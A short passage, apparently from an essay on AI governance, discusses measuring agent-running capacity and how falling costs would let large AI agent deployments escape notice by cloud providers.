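Regulators would have to choose the right unit of measurement. Li found that the world's capacity to run agents has been growing faster than its capacity for arithmetic. A rule that counted only arithmetic would therefore miss much of the growth in what the chips can do.

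This kind of oversight also gets harder as costs fall. Running 10,000 agents for a month at $4 an hour, the lowest rate in Peter Steinberger's experiment, costs about $29 million, and a cloud company would notice a customer spending that much. If the cost falls 13-fold per year, the same work would cost about $170,000 after two years. Most of that saving would probably come from using less computing, so the customer would look much like any other medium-sized business. Someone who runs an open-weight model on privately owned chips wouldn't appear in the cloud company's records.
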